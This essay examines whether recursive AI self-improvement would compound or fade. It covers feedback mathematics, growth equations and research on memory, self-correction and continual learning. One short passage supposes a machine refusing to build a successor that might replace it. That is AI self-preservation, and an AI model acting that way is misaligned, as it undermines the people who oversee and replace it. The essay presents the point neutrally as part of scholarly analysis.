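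Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, puts the same issue in economic terms. He asks about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment," or how much additional thinking ability a system gains when it uses its thinking to improve its algorithms or get more computing power. To show why the size of the return matters so much, he describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron led to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000-fold before the team shut it down after 28 minutes. Yudkowsky uses the pile to separate three possibilities for AI, without claiming that AI will behave like uranium.

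In the first scenario, which Yudkowsky calls an intelligence fizzle, returns are poor because most problems require exponentially more computing power for each further gain. Suppose a system puts in 1,000 units of work and gets back only the base-2 logarithm, about 10. Adding those 10 units to the next round raises the return from 9.97 to 9.98, and after that it hardly moves. In the second, intelligence combustion, AI behaves like the world economy, which has long reinvested its gains and grown at a roughly steady percentage rate. He attributes something like this view to the economist Robin Hanson. In the third, the explosion, returns are high and come quickly.

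Yudkowsky favours the third, partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so large gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder to get. People have also never been able to use their inventions to enlarge or speed up their own brains, as an AI could. He concedes that the evolutionary argument is "incredibly oversimplified." It is also weak evidence about how hard the next improvement to a language model will be, because natural selection works very differently from an engineer.

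Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort applied to improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, notes that this equation is true by definition. It predicts nothing until someone works out how the two quantities will change.

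Bostrom expected effort to rise once machines reached human level, first because they would attract investment and then because they would do more of the work themselves. He called the point where a system drives most of its own improvement the "crossover." The guide uses Google to illustrate how far away this point can be. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent half a percent of their working time on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time, so their next improvement would arrive very slightly sooner. If Google's products did nearly all of its staff's work, the same 10% would speed up almost everything they did. According to the guide, Bostrom's argument rests on the unstated assumption that either the crossover is close or growth will be explosive even before it.

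He also expected recalcitrance to be low, since a new human-level machine could get much better by reading the whole internet or buying more hardware. A commenter on the guide asked why a machine wouldn't have done these things before reaching human level. The commenter was right at least about reading, since language models do their reading in pretraining, long before they can do research.

Thorstad makes the most thorough case that gains will shrink. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. For example, keeping the capacity of computer chips doubling on schedule took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. This undercuts Bostrom, who assumed that such doublings took roughly constant effort and inferred that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, was falling.

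One reply is that AI systems doing research would not tire, retire or forget. Thorstad grants that they would be better at holding large amounts of knowledge, but the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking. The number of researchers also matters, however. Chip designers' discoveries did not produce thousands more chip designers, whereas a discovery in AI can make AI researchers better, cheaper and more numerous. Gains fade only if the problems get harder faster than the supply of research grows, and reasoning alone can't tell us whether they will.

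Bottlenecks are a separate problem because they can hold back progress even when there are plenty of ideas. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays as slow as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. For AI, the slow part might be building a power station or finishing a training run. Chollet goes further and claims that bottlenecks and counter-reactions make self-improving systems progress in a roughly straight line. MIRI replies that the world economy has grown exponentially because people find ways around shortages, and that an intelligent machine would look for ways around them too. This refutes the claim of straight-line progress, but exponential growth can still be too slow to be an explosion. Thorstad calculates that something growing by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

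Thorstad's evidence from performance is less convincing. He cites research showing that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in several areas, including chess and Go ratings. But those ratings are logarithmic. A rating lead of 400 means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred. A linear gain in rating is therefore an exponential gain in the expected ratio of scores, which is the problem with units that Chalmers admitted.

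Thorstad argues against the claim that a long period of accelerating growth will leave machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He warns against extending a trend too far, and mentions a 1960 model in which continued growth would have made the world's population infinite by 2026. But he allows that falling returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Machines could therefore pass people by a wide margin before their improvement slowed. Good would probably have called that an intelligence explosion, since he required only that human intelligence be left far behind.

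### Nothing stops the process

Good slides from what the machine "could" do to what "would" happen. A machine that can design a better one may never do so.

Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacle, ahead of disasters and resource shortages. A machine might not want a successor because its designers made it that way, or because it is intelligent enough to see that a successor would not be in its interests. For example, a more capable machine with slightly different aims might replace it. Good replied to the story about the reluctant machine that it could improve itself with new equipment instead. This works for a machine that is worried about losing its job, but not for one that wants to stay as it is or one whose owners forbid any improvement.

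Davidson, Halperin and colleagues point out in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that AI laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones. Competition makes it hard for any one laboratory to stop. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would probably not block such research, because a foreign power might then get there first.

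Even if most machines were reluctant to create better ones, a single machine more intelligent than any person and keen to do so might be enough to start the process. Chalmers thinks this may be right if that machine comes first. If it comes later, other machines of similar ability might be able to control it.

Good did not make the explosion depend on docility, but a docile machine would obey if people told it not to design a successor. An explosion would then happen only if people allowed it, so Good cannot call it unquestionable without knowing what they will choose.

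### Has Good earned "unquestionably"?

It is a conceptual truth that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good's definition implies that his machine would be better at it than any person. To conclude that the machine can improve on itself, the argument also needs Chalmers's point that people built the first one, and the assumption that it designs better than all of its makers together. Repeating the step depends on the empirical claim that a better designer can always make a significantly better machine, although the form of an induction makes it look like pure logic.

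The other premises are empirical. A definition cannot settle whether anyone will build an ultraintelligent machine, how fast the gains shrink, or whether anything intervenes. Some of the answers depend on decisions people have not yet made.

Good's "unquestionably" is therefore justified for one step at most. A machine that was a better designer than all people together could design something better than itself, unless it was already at the limit of what is possible. Whether an explosion would follow depends mostly on the size of the gains, and neither side has proved its case about them. Thorstad argues that believers have not produced strong enough evidence, but this does not show that the gains must fade. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate which layer of bricks would make his pile critical, but Yudkowsky, who takes the explosion more seriously than almost anyone, wrote in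 2013 that we should not expect to make such precise calculations about AI.

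## When repeated improvement compounds and when it fades

Exact figures for AI may be unavailable, but the arithmetic of feedback is well understood. It helps distinguish the several things people call "acceleration," which lead to very different futures, and identify the fairly specific conditions a true runaway needs.

### One gain, a higher speed and a rising speed

Suppose a laboratory's models improve by 10 points a year on some test, and one of its researchers finds a trick that adds 5 points to any model. The laboratory moves half a year ahead of its old schedule and stays there, because it still gains 10 points a year.

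A second laboratory starts from the same place and gets a tool that doubles the speed of its research. From then on, it gains a steady 20 points a year. The doubling alone does not start an explosion, because the speed rises again only if the faster research produces a better tool.

In a third laboratory, each year's progress makes the next year's 20% larger, so it gains 10 points, then 12, then 14.4. It trails the laboratory with the tool for seven years and passes it in the eighth. After twenty years it has gained about 1,870 points, against 400 for the laboratory with the tool and 205 for the one with the trick. Only the third laboratory's gains compound, but a comparison after five years would show the laboratory with the tool well ahead.

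AI could still be dangerous if it sped up research only once. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### A chain of gains

We can measure progress in rounds instead of years, where one round means building a model and using it to help build the next. Suppose the first round's gain is 10 points and each later gain is *k* times the previous one.

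With *k* at 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total approaches 20 points but never passes it. The total for any fading chain approaches the first gain divided by 1 − *k*, which is 100 points when *k* is 0.9 and 1,000 when *k* is 0.99. A chain can therefore produce a large total gain even though it fades. With *k* at 1, every round adds 10 points. With *k* at 1.2, the tenth gain is about 52 points, the twentieth is about 320, and the total grows without limit.

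Chains with *k* just below 1 and just above 1 look almost identical at the start. After five rounds, a chain with *k* at 0.98 has gained 48 points and one with *k* at 1.02 has gained 52. The first chain's total gain will stay below 500 points, while the second's will grow without limit. Tests of language models are too noisy to distinguish the two reliably after so few rounds.

The chain also leaves out how long each round takes. If *k* is 1.2 but each round takes 20% longer than the last, the laboratory gains the same number of points every year. Progress can also speed up without going far. If each gain is half the last but each round takes only a third as long, the speed of progress rises by half every round, yet the total stops at 20 points after one and a half times the length of the first round.

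Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates a number much like *k* from things a laboratory could try to measure. The number is the boost that a more capable model could give to research, multiplied by the share of that boost that survives testing, training and release, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. In an invented example, one extra unit of capability makes research 8% more productive, half of this boost survives, and each unit makes the next 5% harder to get. The result is 0.5 × 8 / 5, or 0.8. If the laboratory then streamlines its testing so that three quarters of the boost survives, the result rises to 1.2, which crosses the threshold without a better model.

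When Burtsev's number is below 1, the effect of a small extra improvement fades over later generations, though the laboratory may still advance quickly because it is hiring people or buying chips. When the number is above 1, the effect grows, perhaps too slowly for anyone to notice at first. Burtsev therefore concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a compounding loop.

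The yearly rate of improvement also depends on the length of a development cycle. In each cycle, an improvement can grow by at most a factor that Burtsev calls the reproduction number, however much research a laboratory fits into the cycle. If that number is 1.2, the improvement can grow by a factor of at most 1.44 a year with six-month cycles, or nearly 9 with one-month cycles.

Laboratories also learn from one another, so improvement can compound across an industry even if it would fade in each laboratory alone. For example, each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories might lead to 0.7 further units there and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain improvement by itself, but across both, each unit leads to 1.1 more. Someone who measured only one company could miss this.

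### The growth equation

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion replace rounds with continuous change. The speed of improvement depends on how capable the system already is:

dA/dt = c × A^p

Here *A* is capability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises, *c* is a constant, and the exponent *p* sets how strongly that rate depends on capability. A system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast if *p* is 1 and four times as fast if *p* is 2.

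Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the results for different values of *p* are as follows.

| Exponent *p* | Each later doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | twice as long as the last | a straight line |
| 0.5 | 41% longer | faster than a line, slower than an exponential |
| 1 | the same time | exponential growth |
| 1.1 | 7% less time | infinity after about 15 years |
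| 2 | half the time | infinity after 2 years |

Below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as capability rises. At 1, it is constant. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and the curve approaches a vertical asymptote at a definite date. Mathematicians call that point a singularity, a much more exact meaning than Vinge's.

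The roboticist Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that any exponent above 1 makes growth become infinite in a finite time, which is longer the closer the exponent is to 1. With an exponent of 1.01 and a first doubling that takes one year, this happens after about 145 years.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as a percentage growth rate that rises with *A* while outside inputs such as staff and chips stay fixed. In this equation, that requires an exponent above 1. This condition is stricter than the one in the chain of gains. With *k* at 1.2 and rounds of equal length, the laboratory gains more points every round, but its percentage growth approaches a steady 20% per round, which is ordinary exponential growth.

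### Crowded researchers and harder ideas

The exponent depends on how research works, and the usual way to break it down comes from the economist Charles Jones. In 1995 he proposed an equation for how research labour produces new technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

For AI, *A* is computational efficiency, the amount of work of a given quality that a system does with a given amount of computing power. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive that labour is.

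The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for crowding, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and need coordinating. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if λ is 0.5, it increases the speed by only 41%. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth rate from the same researchers halves by the time efficiency has quadrupled.

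With a fixed staff, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β. If ideas get harder to find, the exponent is below 1 and growth is slower than exponential. Farming, like chip design, has needed more and more researchers to maintain a steady rate of growth.

AI changes the picture if it can do the research itself. Ord sets out the derivation, which follows a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues. The amount of AI labour is the computing power available, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency with which the AI uses it. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting *L* = *C* × *A* into Jones's equation gives:

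dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If *C* stays fixed, this is the growth equation with *p* = 1 + λ − β, so *p* is greater than 1 only if λ is greater than β.

Each time efficiency doubles, the number of AI researchers also doubles, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ. New ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15%, so after ten doublings the next takes a quarter as long as the first did. If the two values are swapped, it takes four times as long.

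Papers on this subject use the letter *r* for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent, 1 + λ − β. Other writers use it for the ratio λ/β, which measures how many times efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, so either one shows whether growth is explosive, but they give different values for how explosive it is. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, the exponent is 1.3 and the ratio is 2. A reader who mistook that 2 for an exponent would expect each doubling to take half as long as the last, when it would take about 81% as long.

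The derivation treats AI researchers as complete replacements for human ones and covers only their number, though more intelligent AI researchers might also have better ideas. An older model, from *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), covers the period when people and machines share the work. In it, people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computers add to it in proportion to their speed, and each addition to knowledge multiplies that speed.

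If people alone would double computer speeds every two years, computers in Moravec's model are less than 1% faster than that trend fourteen years before the asymptote, about 55% faster three years before it, and twelve times faster three months before it. Moravec thought his assumption about knowledge was "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect. But he still found an asymptote under some much weaker assumptions, and the long period of nearly normal growth before it could leave people with little warning.

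Cunningham and colleagues generalise the condition by treating the loop as a series of links and multiplying their strengths. For instance, 1% more algorithmic efficiency might make models 0.8% more capable, and models 1% more capable might speed up research by 0.5%. The loop through the models then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If past efficiency gains also help research directly with a strength of 0.5, adding the two gives 0.9, just short of the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration. If either link in the loop through the models were zero, that loop would contribute nothing.

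Links can also weaken as the loop runs. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel is already 50% efficient, AI research can at most double its efficiency. An AI that excelled at this work would cause only a brief burst of growth, unless it also became good at work with more room for improvement.

Assuming fixed computing power makes the condition stricter than it would be in practice. Better models earn more money, which buys more chips. This second loop is slower than the first, but the two together can pass the threshold even when neither does alone.

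### Solomonoff's infinity

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, made one of the first calculations of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He noted that the amount of computing a dollar could buy was doubling about every four years, and he assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists. The doubling time would therefore fall to two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones.

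Ord gives a simplified model in which artificial scientists run on the chips they are improving, so every doubling in chip speed doubles their speed and halves the wait for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The full series of waits adds up to 4 years, so in the model the chips become infinitely fast at the end of year 4.

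Solomonoff's original model is more complicated because it includes the cost of the artificial scientists. If a year's budget could buy enough machines to match the whole human community at the starting price, the model reached infinity in 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it took 21.51, so a budget a hundred times smaller made the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that such results in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, but he thought hundredfold growth was very likely in the 11 years of the tenth-budget case.

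The model's weakest assumption is that ideas never get harder to find. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, and the researchers are twice as fast each time, the wait between doublings shrinks by a quarter rather than a half. The waits are 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, and the researchers' speed becomes infinite in year 8 instead of year 4. If each doubling takes exactly twice as much research, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes 2 years. If it takes more than twice as much, the waits get longer and the explosion never starts.

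Thorstad's figure for computer chips, an 18-fold rise in research effort between 1971 and 2014, looks less discouraging when spread over the doublings in that period. At one doubling every two years, each took about 14% more research than the last, far less than the 100% that would cancel a doubling of the researchers. However, the figure is for chips, not language models, and doesn't include the growing cost of the factories.

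A second weakness is that the waits shrink without limit. Designing, building and installing a new generation of chips must take some minimum time. Suppose that minimum is half a year. The first three doublings still arrive on schedule, by year 3.5, and after that there is one every half year. At year 4, the chips are 16 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast. By year 10 they are about 65,000 times as fast, whereas a steady doubling every 2 years would have made them 32 times as fast. If the minimum were three months, they would be over 500 million times as fast by year 10.

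### Why the time per round matters so much

In the growth equation, every gain, however small, immediately contributes to the next. A real loop has delays, because a laboratory has to train and test a model before it can help build another. Ord calls the time taken by one pass through the loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a vertical asymptote is possible.

If capability starts at 2 and grows continuously at a yearly rate equal to its square, it reaches infinity after six months. If the improvement comes in yearly rounds instead, capability goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It soon becomes absurdly large but stays finite. The same is true of any rule, because a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount, can't add up to infinity.

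An asymptote would require infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner must cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on. Generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that their total stays finite. If the first round takes a year and each later one is 10% shorter, all the rounds together take 10 years. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit, though very slowly, and there is no asymptote. Ord's other condition is that capability grows without limit over the rounds. The earlier chain that stopped at 20 points fails this condition, even though its rounds shrank quickly.

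Together, the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for an asymptote, but whether a curve has one is a poor guide to how fast the world would change. Ord compares two loops. In the first, each round multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value, and the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. This loop has no asymptote, but a system that starts at 1 reaches a capability 620 digits long in just over two years. In the second loop, the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to capability, and the rounds shrink very slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01. This loop has an asymptote about a century away, but one year before it, after some 10^200 rounds, capability has risen by only about 460.

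Growth can be faster than exponential without having a vertical asymptote. Moravec found such a case in the continuous equation by multiplying *A* by 1 + log *A*. Starting from 1, capability reaches about 600 after two units of time and 194 million after three, but it remains finite at all times. In continuous equations, this kind of growth occurs only in a narrow range of cases between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote. When each round of improvement takes some minimum time, strong feedback normally produces this kind of growth.

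Ord thinks generation times will almost certainly have a lower limit. Some loops, such as inventing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking method, take decades. Improving pretraining takes months. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, but the scaffold is a small part of what makes a model good at research, so the gains from that loop alone would probably run out soon.

In the explosion he finds plausible, progress is exponential while people do the research, then faster than exponential as AI shortens each round. When the rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and finally levels off at some ceiling.

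This could easily be an intelligence explosion in Good's looser sense, but it would not be one in the strict sense of Cunningham and colleagues, who reserve the term for capability that reaches infinity in finite time. Good's sense seems better for most purposes, because nobody in this debate appears to expect infinite capability.

Ord stresses that a finite stretch of data can't confirm or rule out an asymptote, because growth could later slow down or speed up. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential. If this pattern continued, it would never reach an asymptote, but it would multiply capability by about 310 within a year. Measurements of the current loop are much more useful for judging the next few years, which most people need to know about, than for judging whether the curve ends in infinity.

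### What is *A*?

All the equations use a number for capability, so Chalmers's worry about rescaling becomes a practical problem for anyone trying to tell whether progress is compounding.

Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions on a test correctly, and its successors answer 95%, 97.5% and 98.75%. The gains are 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points, so this is a fading chain with *k* at 0.5. But the average number of questions answered per mistake rises from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, so by that measure the same models form a runaway chain with *k* at 2. The logarithm of this second set of figures rises in a straight line.

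Both scales are valid. Someone who wants help with homework may barely notice the difference between 97.5% and 98.75% accuracy, but that difference halves the error rate, which is a large improvement for an agent that must get hundreds of steps right in a row.

A measure can also become infinite just because of the scale used. If a later model got every question right, its number of questions per mistake would be infinite, but its percentage score would be 100. Ord makes a similar point about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take people. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of tasks METR uses, but it would not show that the model could learn as efficiently as a person or think of an original idea.

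Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. Taking the logarithm of a measure can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but if the measure goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem in another way, by looking at the strength of the whole loop, which is the same whatever scale we use for the step in the middle. In the earlier example, 1% more efficiency made models 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capability sped up research by 0.5%. If we square the capability scale, the first figure becomes 1.6% and the second 0.25%, but their product is still 0.4.

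This works only for acceleration in efficiency. Whether capability is accelerating can still depend on the scale used to measure it, and efficiency may rise quickly while some important abilities hardly improve. Even with unlimited computing power, today's kind of model might not learn to do well at tasks whose answers are hard to grade. The best measure is probably one close to the loop. Burtsev proposes measuring the fall in the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard, which would capture the ability that has to compound.

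### What an observer would need to see

Fast progress alone can't reveal a compounding loop. A convincing case would need most of the following:

- Research speeds up by a growing percentage over several generations of models, even after the observer subtracts the effect of extra staff, chips and data. To do this, outsiders would need to know how laboratories divide their spending among those inputs.
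- Each better model makes research faster, and the extra speed reaches the next model instead of getting lost in review, testing or queues for chips.
- The boost from each generation outweighs the growing difficulty of the work, on a scale that the observer chose beforehand.
- AI helps with the slow and hard-to-check parts of research as well as with tasks like speeding up kernels, where the gains soon hit a ceiling.
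- Generation times keep falling, and there is some evidence of how low they can go. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report them, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

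## Why a chat model does not improve itself by being used

Gains can compound only if something from each round carries over to the next. A chat model's weights stay fixed during ordinary use, so what it works out in one conversation doesn't make it better at the next.

This is true of the plain chat model. But companies and researchers have added memory, notes and ways of changing the weights, and some of these let a system improve with experience.

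### From message to answer

Suppose a user asks a chat model to fix a slow database query. A program run by the company that operates the model combines the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new message into one text, the model's context. The model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of a word. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The model calculates these probabilities using its weights, which do not change while it answers.

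If the first fix fails and the user complains, the second attempt is often better because the failed fix and the complaint are now in the context. After an hour, the conversation may contain a method that neither the user nor the model had at the start. When the user closes the window, the servers discard their intermediate calculations. The company may store the transcript, but the model doesn't go back and read it. The next person with a slow query gets a model with the same weights and starts without that method.

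A model's behaviour depends on its weights and its context, so experience has only two routes into the future, as Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether agents learn on the job, expresses learning as an update rule. In words, it is:

new weights, new notes = U(old weights, old notes, experience)

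"Notes" here means anything the system saves outside the weights, and U is its learning procedure. In a plain chat, neither the weights nor the notes change. If either changes, gains can accumulate. For learning itself to compound, U must also improve, so that the system learns more from the same experience than it would have before. *Continual Learning Exam* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for lasting improvements to U.

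### Thinking longer and checking the answer

Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is part of the context, so the model can build on its own intermediate results, but it disappears with the rest of the context. More reasoning also eventually stops helping. *AREX-2* (2026), which describes an agent that revises its solutions over many rounds, measures the gain by how many rounds are productive before further ones stop helping, and how much each productive round adds on average. The developers trained the model on records of such revision to make it better at revising, but using the agent does not train the model.

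Asking a model to check its own answers can make them worse. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, without any outside information. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on school mathematics problems and from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice common-sense questions. GPT-4's mathematics score fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. The models could not reliably distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning, and on the mathematics problems GPT-3.5 changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

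Earlier studies had found large gains because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With this help, GPT-3.5's common-sense score rose to 89.7%. Guessing alone would produce most of that rise. Each question has five options, so guessing up to twice among the other four after a wrong answer would fix half of the errors and raise the score to about 88%.

Later models are better at correcting their own reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and let them continue. A range of openly available models, including some without special training for long reasoning, corrected the errors within the same answer. But a planted error may be easier to catch than a real misunderstanding, because the model's other knowledge contradicts it.

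However good self-correction became, it would improve only the current answer. The model would start the next conversation with the same ability to correct itself, and only more training would improve that ability.

### Memories and notes

Some chat products save memories. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a component writes and stores a short text after each task, and the system later retrieves relevant texts and puts them into the context. This lets information persist between tasks, so a model that has saved the fact that a user's financial year starts in April can get the dates right next month.

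*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) measures how much such memories help by running each system with and without its accumulated experience. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that works this out early needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

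The researchers divided each system's gain from experience by the most it could have gained. A system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it would have gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best result was 25.4%, from a system that kept the whole history in its context. GPT-5.4 reached 20.1% this way but only 7.8% when it kept a notepad instead. Saved memories often did harm, because systems drew false general lessons from a few cases or held on to beliefs that were no longer true.

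Those models date from early 2026. *Continual Learning Exam*, from October, tests newer models on 120 professional assignments, each with five linked levels. The models' weights stay fixed, but they keep notes. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the assignments. These figures show that the work is hard, but they don't measure how much the notes helped, because the test had no run in which the system lost its notes between assignments.

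An agent that keeps notes for weeks would go through this cycle many times. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar cycle with games. A model with fixed weights played a batch of games, studied the results, and revised a store of notes, strategies and small programs that carried over to the next round. The researchers then scored it on separate games that it couldn't study.

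Some of the gains were large. Over 20 rounds of chess, Claude Fable 5 went from 37.5% to an average of 73.3% in the last five rounds. It wrote its own chess engine and kept repairing it, for instance adding a search for ways out of check after a mistake had exposed its king. GPT-5.6 Sol started near zero and reached 36.9%. Several other models stayed about where they began, and a few got worse. GPT-5.6 Luna did not use its notes and tools on about 98% of the moves where they could have helped. Claude Opus 5 improved a lot at Go, but in the final round it introduced an error into one of its tools and its score dropped sharply.

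If the agents' ability to learn had also grown, later rounds should have brought bigger gains than early ones. In the adventure game NetHack, Claude Opus 5.5 roughly tripled its score over 40 rounds, but 90% of the rise in the fitted curve came by round 11. GPT-5.6 Sol's chess score peaked at round 12, still far from 100%, where scores against a fixed opponent have to flatten. The agents accumulated knowledge about a game, but there is little sign that they got better at acquiring it.

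Chess is also very different from designing AI. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested whether experience from some AI research tasks helps with others. For five models it helped on more tasks than it hurt, but for Gemini and LongCat the reverse was true. With only 19 tasks, this is weak evidence of a modest benefit.

### Rewriting the instructions

An agent can also revise its own standing instructions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes agents that do this and reorganise their memory while the model's weights stay frozen. Revising instructions comes closer to improving U, since an instruction can be about learning. For example, an agent that adds "test each idea on a small example before changing the code" may learn more from all its later work.

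But a model with the same weights writes the instruction, judges whether it helped and then has to follow it. In one GPT-5.5 run that Singh and colleagues describe, the agent repeatedly noted that it should load its saved chess program right away, but it kept spending its first steps listing and reading files. GPT-5.5 also used its saved tools at nearly every relevant move for several rounds of chess, then used them at no more than half of the relevant moves, although the tools had not changed.

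Old and new lessons must also share the limited space in the context, and the model uses computing power to read them every time. Better instructions can bring out a skill that the weights already support, but they are a poor way to teach a model something that takes thousands of examples to learn. Teaching that probably requires changing the weights.

### Continual learning

Continual learning means continuing to improve from experience without losing what one already knows. For a language model, the most ambitious version is updating the weights during use, which is hard for at least three reasons.

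One reason a chat model does not improve itself by being used is that the same weights support many different skills, so an update that improves one can damage another. Researchers showed in 1989 that training a neural network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned earlier, and the problem remains unsolved.

Another problem is bad data. Users make mistakes, approve wrong answers, and sometimes try to corrupt a model. In *Continual Learning Bench*, a false belief stayed in a note that someone could delete, but a false belief in the weights is much harder to find. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning during use absorbed changed facts better than the other methods tested, but was still sensitive to noisy rewards.

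The third reason is the need for safety checks. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that test results, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights. If the weights changed every night, Monday's safety tests would not cover Friday's model. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the approved weights file, but acknowledges that one of the eight steps in its argument is still open. Even if the file stayed the same, someone would have to check that the model still behaved safely after learning.

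#### SEAL

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system built at MIT in which a language model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. A program trains the model on that list by adjusting a small set of added weights, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If a list leads to good answers, the program trains the model to write more lists like it.

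Before training on the passage, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, while adding the model's own lists raised it to 39.7%. The score rose to 47.0% once the model had been trained to write such lists, slightly above the 46.3% achieved with lists from the much larger GPT-4.1.

The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% came from the model getting better at turning the same passages into lasting knowledge, so U in the update rule had improved. But the gains diminished after two rounds of practice, and when the researchers gave SEAL one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. The practice also required questions with known answers for every passage, which a chat model in ordinary use doesn't have.

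*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, notes that a model could in principle write any code to change itself. But in both studies, the model chooses only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure does the rest.

#### Systems from 2026

Newer systems update their weights while they work. The system in *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) does this behind an ordinary chat interface and stores past episodes so that it can train on them more than once. A chat model can therefore learn from use. On the one adversarial task the system's developers tried, updating the weights worked better than keeping experience in the context and led to less forgetting.

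In a broader comparison in November 2026, Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, streams of related tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one code library. They scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. Without learning, it succeeded 28.8% of the time. With records of its earlier attempts in its context, it reached 49.4%. Adding reinforcement learning on those attempts raised this to 51.6%.

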